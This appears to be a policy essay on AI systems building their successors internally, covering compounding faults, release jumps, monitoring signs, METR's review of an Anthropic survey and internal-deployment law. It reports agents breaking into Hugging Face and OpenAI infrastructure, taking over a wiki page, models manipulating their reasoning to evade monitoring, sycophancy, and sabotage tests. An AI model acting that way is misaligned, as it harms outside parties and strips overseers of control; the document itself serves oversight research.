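An unreleased system can also affect the public through the models it helps build. If it writes training data or code for the next model, some of its faults may pass into that model and eventually into one that the developer releases. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound this way, becoming more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

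Suppose a model behaves badly in one task out of 10,000, and the rate doubles with each successor. After ten generations, it would be about one task in ten. Nobody knows whether real faults would grow like this. Developers test for them, and better AI systems could help find and correct them, so the rate might fall instead.

Deliberate sabotage would be harder to detect. Ord points out that in a chain of successors, a single system with bad aims could corrupt every later one. Testing only the final model might not reveal where the problem began, and outsiders could not have noticed it in earlier systems that never left the company.

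A system can cause harm outside the laboratory before its developer has finished testing it. Chan and colleagues write that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and obtained private information. Keeping a model unreleased limits who can use it, but the model can still affect people other than its developer.

### The jump when a release comes

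If an internal loop ran for a long time, the first release afterwards could be a much larger step than any the public had seen. In the earlier example of accelerating progress with three-month cycles, software becomes 110 times as efficient in the two years after full automation. A developer that released a model every six months would spread this gain over four releases, with successive improvements of about 2.1, 2.4, 3.5 and 6.1 times. A developer that released nothing until the end would deliver the whole gain at once.

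Much of that jump would come from the wait itself. Even at today's pace, two years without a release would produce a gain of about 40 times. The two cases differ far more after two and a half years, when the gain would be roughly 100 times at today's pace and 1,900 times in the accelerating case. These are gains in efficiency, so they don't mean the new model would be 1,900 times as intelligent, and a developer might use them to offer the same abilities more cheaply.

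Ord emphasises that a large jump would force society to deal with very powerful systems before it had the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do. When an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users in 2025, OpenAI started withdrawing the update after three days. A similar fault that first appeared in a system many generations more capable could do more damage in the same time.

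Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related change in how technology spreads. The internet reached most homes gradually, as prices fell and connections improved, so people could learn to use it while it was still slow and limited. New AI abilities can now reach hundreds of millions of users in a day. Hospitals and factories would still adopt a much more capable system slowly, which would spread out its effects there, but a hacker or an army ready to use it immediately would face much less delay.

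The jump would also widen the gap between competitors. If a developer's progress became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would trail by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one developer ends up far ahead of all the others.

A developer could reduce the shock by saving each system in the chain and releasing them one at a time, or by giving outsiders time to prepare. Anthropic tried the second approach with Mythos Preview by letting selected partners look for software flaws before similar models became widely available. Six weeks after the partners got access, maintainers of open-source software were known to have patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported. A developer that kept its whole loop secret would not give maintainers even that head start.

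## What outsiders can see, and which rules apply before release

People outside a company could prepare for an internal loop only if they knew it was running. If the developer released nothing, they would have no product to test and would depend on what it chose to publish or was legally required to report.

### From outside and from inside

Hutter, a computer scientist, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that even a close observer might not recognise an intelligence explosion. He imagined ordinary people watching a society of intelligent programs inside computers. In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into ever more efficient computers. The watchers could at first record what the programs did and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they did so. Later their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties.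 The programs would also have good reason to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. In an "outward" explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of the same efficiency. People would certainly notice that, because they would be competing with the machines for resources.

The programs might not notice an explosion either. If extra computing power sped up their whole world equally, their lives would feel the same, but the world outside would seem slower. If the extra power were used to add programs instead, their society might invent things faster without any program becoming more intelligent.

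Hutter's watchers can see everything but eventually understand none of it. People outside an AI company have a simpler problem, which is that they cannot see inside. The company's staff are in a better position than either of Hutter's groups, because they can track dates and compare this month's model with last month's. But they can fall behind too. One of their main tools is reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

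The difference between inward and outward growth also affects what outsiders can see of a real company. Outward growth would need new data centres, which are hard to hide. A software intelligence explosion would be inward, since it would run on chips the company already had. Outsiders would find this kind hardest to detect because the company's buildings would look the same. Hutter thought an explosion with fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms, but the economic models published since then leave the possibility open.

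### Signs that a loop has begun

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measurements that companies could track. Some are experiments, such as instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its working environment and counting how many attempts the company's monitoring catches. Others are ordinary records, such as how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes on computing, and which actions AI systems may take without asking anyone.

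No single measurement would settle the matter. A research staff could shrink because of automation or because of a funding problem. It could even grow until just before full automation, because people become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck. Combinations of signs are more informative. For example, there would be good reason to worry if AI systems were taking a larger part in major decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in the systems' work.

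Companies object least to publishing the least informative measurements. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores as having low commercial sensitivity, but these scores can show only that automation is getting closer, not how close it is. They rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive. For the more sensitive measurements, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with the figures combined across the industry.

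Two of the economists behind the work on self-sustaining acceleration also want more data. In their note for METR, they say the most uncertain link in their model is the effect of better AI capabilities on the pace of algorithmic progress. They say the companies released a lot of useful information over the previous six months, but that many more facts would help. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues includes a "wish list".

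Ord would add generation time. Outsiders usually see only release dates, which are a poor substitute because a developer that releases a model every six months may have built one generation or three between releases.

The table compares some of these signs with what the two most forthcoming companies have made public.

| Sign | What a change could mean | What OpenAI and Anthropic publish |
|---|---|---|
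| Scores on AI research tasks | Models could do more of the work | Results for most new models |
| Pretraining loss | Training methods are improving faster | A loss curve from each company |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | AI is helping more | Occasional polls at Anthropic |
| AI's part in major decisions | People are handing over control of research | General statements that people still decide |
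| Attempts by AI to subvert research | The work needs more oversight | Accounts of particular incidents |
| Division of compute | Agents are taking over work, or research is displacing customers | Partial figures from OpenAI |
| Generation time | Cycles are getting shorter | Mostly release dates |

When publication is voluntary, the company also chooses which incidents to disclose. OpenAI described how its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure in July 2026. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence had emerged days earlier that a separate group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

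### A judgement that rested on sixteen people

Even a company that publishes its reasoning may have weak evidence for it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey.

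The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". That answer covered anyone who thought the chance was 1% or 45%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR found no sign that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR objected that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic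 had also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to decide whether stricter safety rules applied.

METR also had a more basic objection, that progress could speed up enormously before AI reached the full automation Anthropic was trying to rule out. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction, the dangers Anthropic was worried about could already be present.

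METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. Outside evidence persuaded it: its own tests of the model, and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A model that never left the company would have no record of public use, and outsiders could test it only if the developer let them.

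METR's review also lagged behind the models in use at Anthropic. METR began its official review on March 6, 2026, ten days after Anthropic had given its staff access to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review explicitly does not cover. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions, and METR hopes to limit such rights in future. METR recommended larger and more neutral surveys, along with figures for algorithmic efficiency and research spending. Outsiders could use both sets of figures to check whether progress was outpacing the resources behind it.

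### What the law requires before release

Most rules for advanced AI began as rules about products, which have a release date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the main European and American rules also cover a system that only its developer uses. The table shows how each of these rules, and a later American framework, applies to such a system.

| Rules | Does purely internal use trigger a duty? | Main gap |
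|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, but this is unsettled | The Act does not clearly say that it covers internal use |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | No definition of "extensive" internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on similar terms | The same, and it covers only models with a link to New York |
| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | No | It is voluntary and concerns access before release |

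**The EU AI Act.** The Act arguably covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. It applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which by the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use". Giving a research agent to staff in a European office seems to fit. The duties for general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, begin only when a company places a model on the market. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model connected to a scaffold and a computing cluster would therefore qualify even without a release.

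Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds this argument persuasive but still calls the matter an open question. The best counter-argument, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, is that the same recital excludes a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose agents were building its next commercial model could hardly claim that their work was inessential to its products. A company that sold nothing could claim the exclusion much more easily, so a development loop that stayed entirely internal might have the best case for exemption.

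The Act also exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for "scientific research and development". Pistillo interprets this phrase by analogy with European chemicals law, which treats controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific, and scaling up production as product development. On this reading, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be science, while using AI to get more performance from the chips that train commercial models would not. The comparison has limits, since physics experiments can be very large and still be science.

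A further exemption covers research on a system before anyone puts it into service. In a chain of successors, it would cover the training of each new system but not the use of the previous one to do that work. An American developer might avoid the rules more easily by keeping its agents, and anything they produced, out of Europe.

Even if the Act applies, regulators learn less about an internal system than about a released one. Under the code of practice, companies must submit detailed reports on a model's abilities when they place it on the market. For purely internal systems, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

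The California and New York laws are clearer because they explicitly cover internal use, although they require public transparency reports only for models that a company makes available to others. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every quarter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger.

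Neither law defines "extensively", and neither gives officials the underlying test results or a way to check the summaries. The summaries are also only quarterly, so if a developer built a successor every three months, officials would receive about one per generation, and fewer if the cycle shortened. SB 53 defines a large developer partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a well-funded company with no customers might fall outside these duties.

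Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register and renew their registration every two years, so officials at least know whom to ask. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a problem, which New York's rules do not do. Those employees may be the only people able to reveal an undeclared loop in which AI systems build their successors.

A US Senate bill from September 2025 would cover internal AI systems but could still miss them in practice. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the system existed. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

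The June 2026 framework, created by executive order, gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Either way, the 30 days are counted back from the release date, and a model that its developer never intends to release doesn't have one.

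### Whether duties should start earlier

The main argument for imposing duties before release is that the most important period may be over by then. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more power than public ones, such as permission to change a company's code or start training runs. They can also change every week, with no new version to prompt a fresh assessment. In other dangerous industries, regulators act before a product reaches customers. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their plans before they test a new drug on people.

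One argument against rules that apply before release is that using a system and testing it are often the same activity. A broad rule would burden ordinary experiments, while companies could avoid a narrow one by calling everything an experiment. Detailed reports would also contain trade secrets that could leak to competitors, and governments would need experts who could understand the reports. Delay has risks too, and Pachocki considers the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly.

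These objections are stronger against requiring permission than against requiring information. Banks and drug companies already give regulators confidential data. Deciding when the duty to report begins is harder. The duty could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, but officials would have to trust the company's description. It could instead depend on how much computing the system had used, which is easier to verify but would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

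OpenAI supports both kinds of rules. It says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Pachocki goes further and wants companies to have to meet safety standards to continue development at all. Auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce these standards, which would apply to a model long before its release. A leading company may gain from rules that also slow its rivals, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

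### OpenAI's summer restrictions

OpenAI's experience in summer 2026 gives some idea of what slowing work before release would involve. When the company restored its training service after the July shutdown, it added much tighter restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

The restriction on Astra, which began on August 7, was narrower. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

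We can estimate the relative sizes of the two groups from these percentages. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 units of compute before August 7. They lost about 59 units, and the other models gained about 50. If those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, the other models started with about 293. Astra's share therefore fell from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

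A developer can quickly restrict its most capable model before release. The restriction on Astra mostly moved the work elsewhere, whereas shutting down a service that many projects shared had reduced the total amount of work. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to compute when new controls apply to it.

It is much less clear how far the August restriction slowed research. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. They do not measure how much staff used Astra as a research agent, which matters more for building a successor. The baseline was also unusual. Between July 20 and August 6, most of Astra's compute in these figures went to testing new safety and security measures, so much of the drop may not have been in ordinary research. Experiments on other models could have been nearly as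 useful as the ones they replaced, or they could have been whatever was ready to run on idle chips. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models.

Outsiders learned these details on September 6, a month after the restriction began and days after OpenAI started releasing Astra. If OpenAI had kept the model internal, it could also have withheld the figures.
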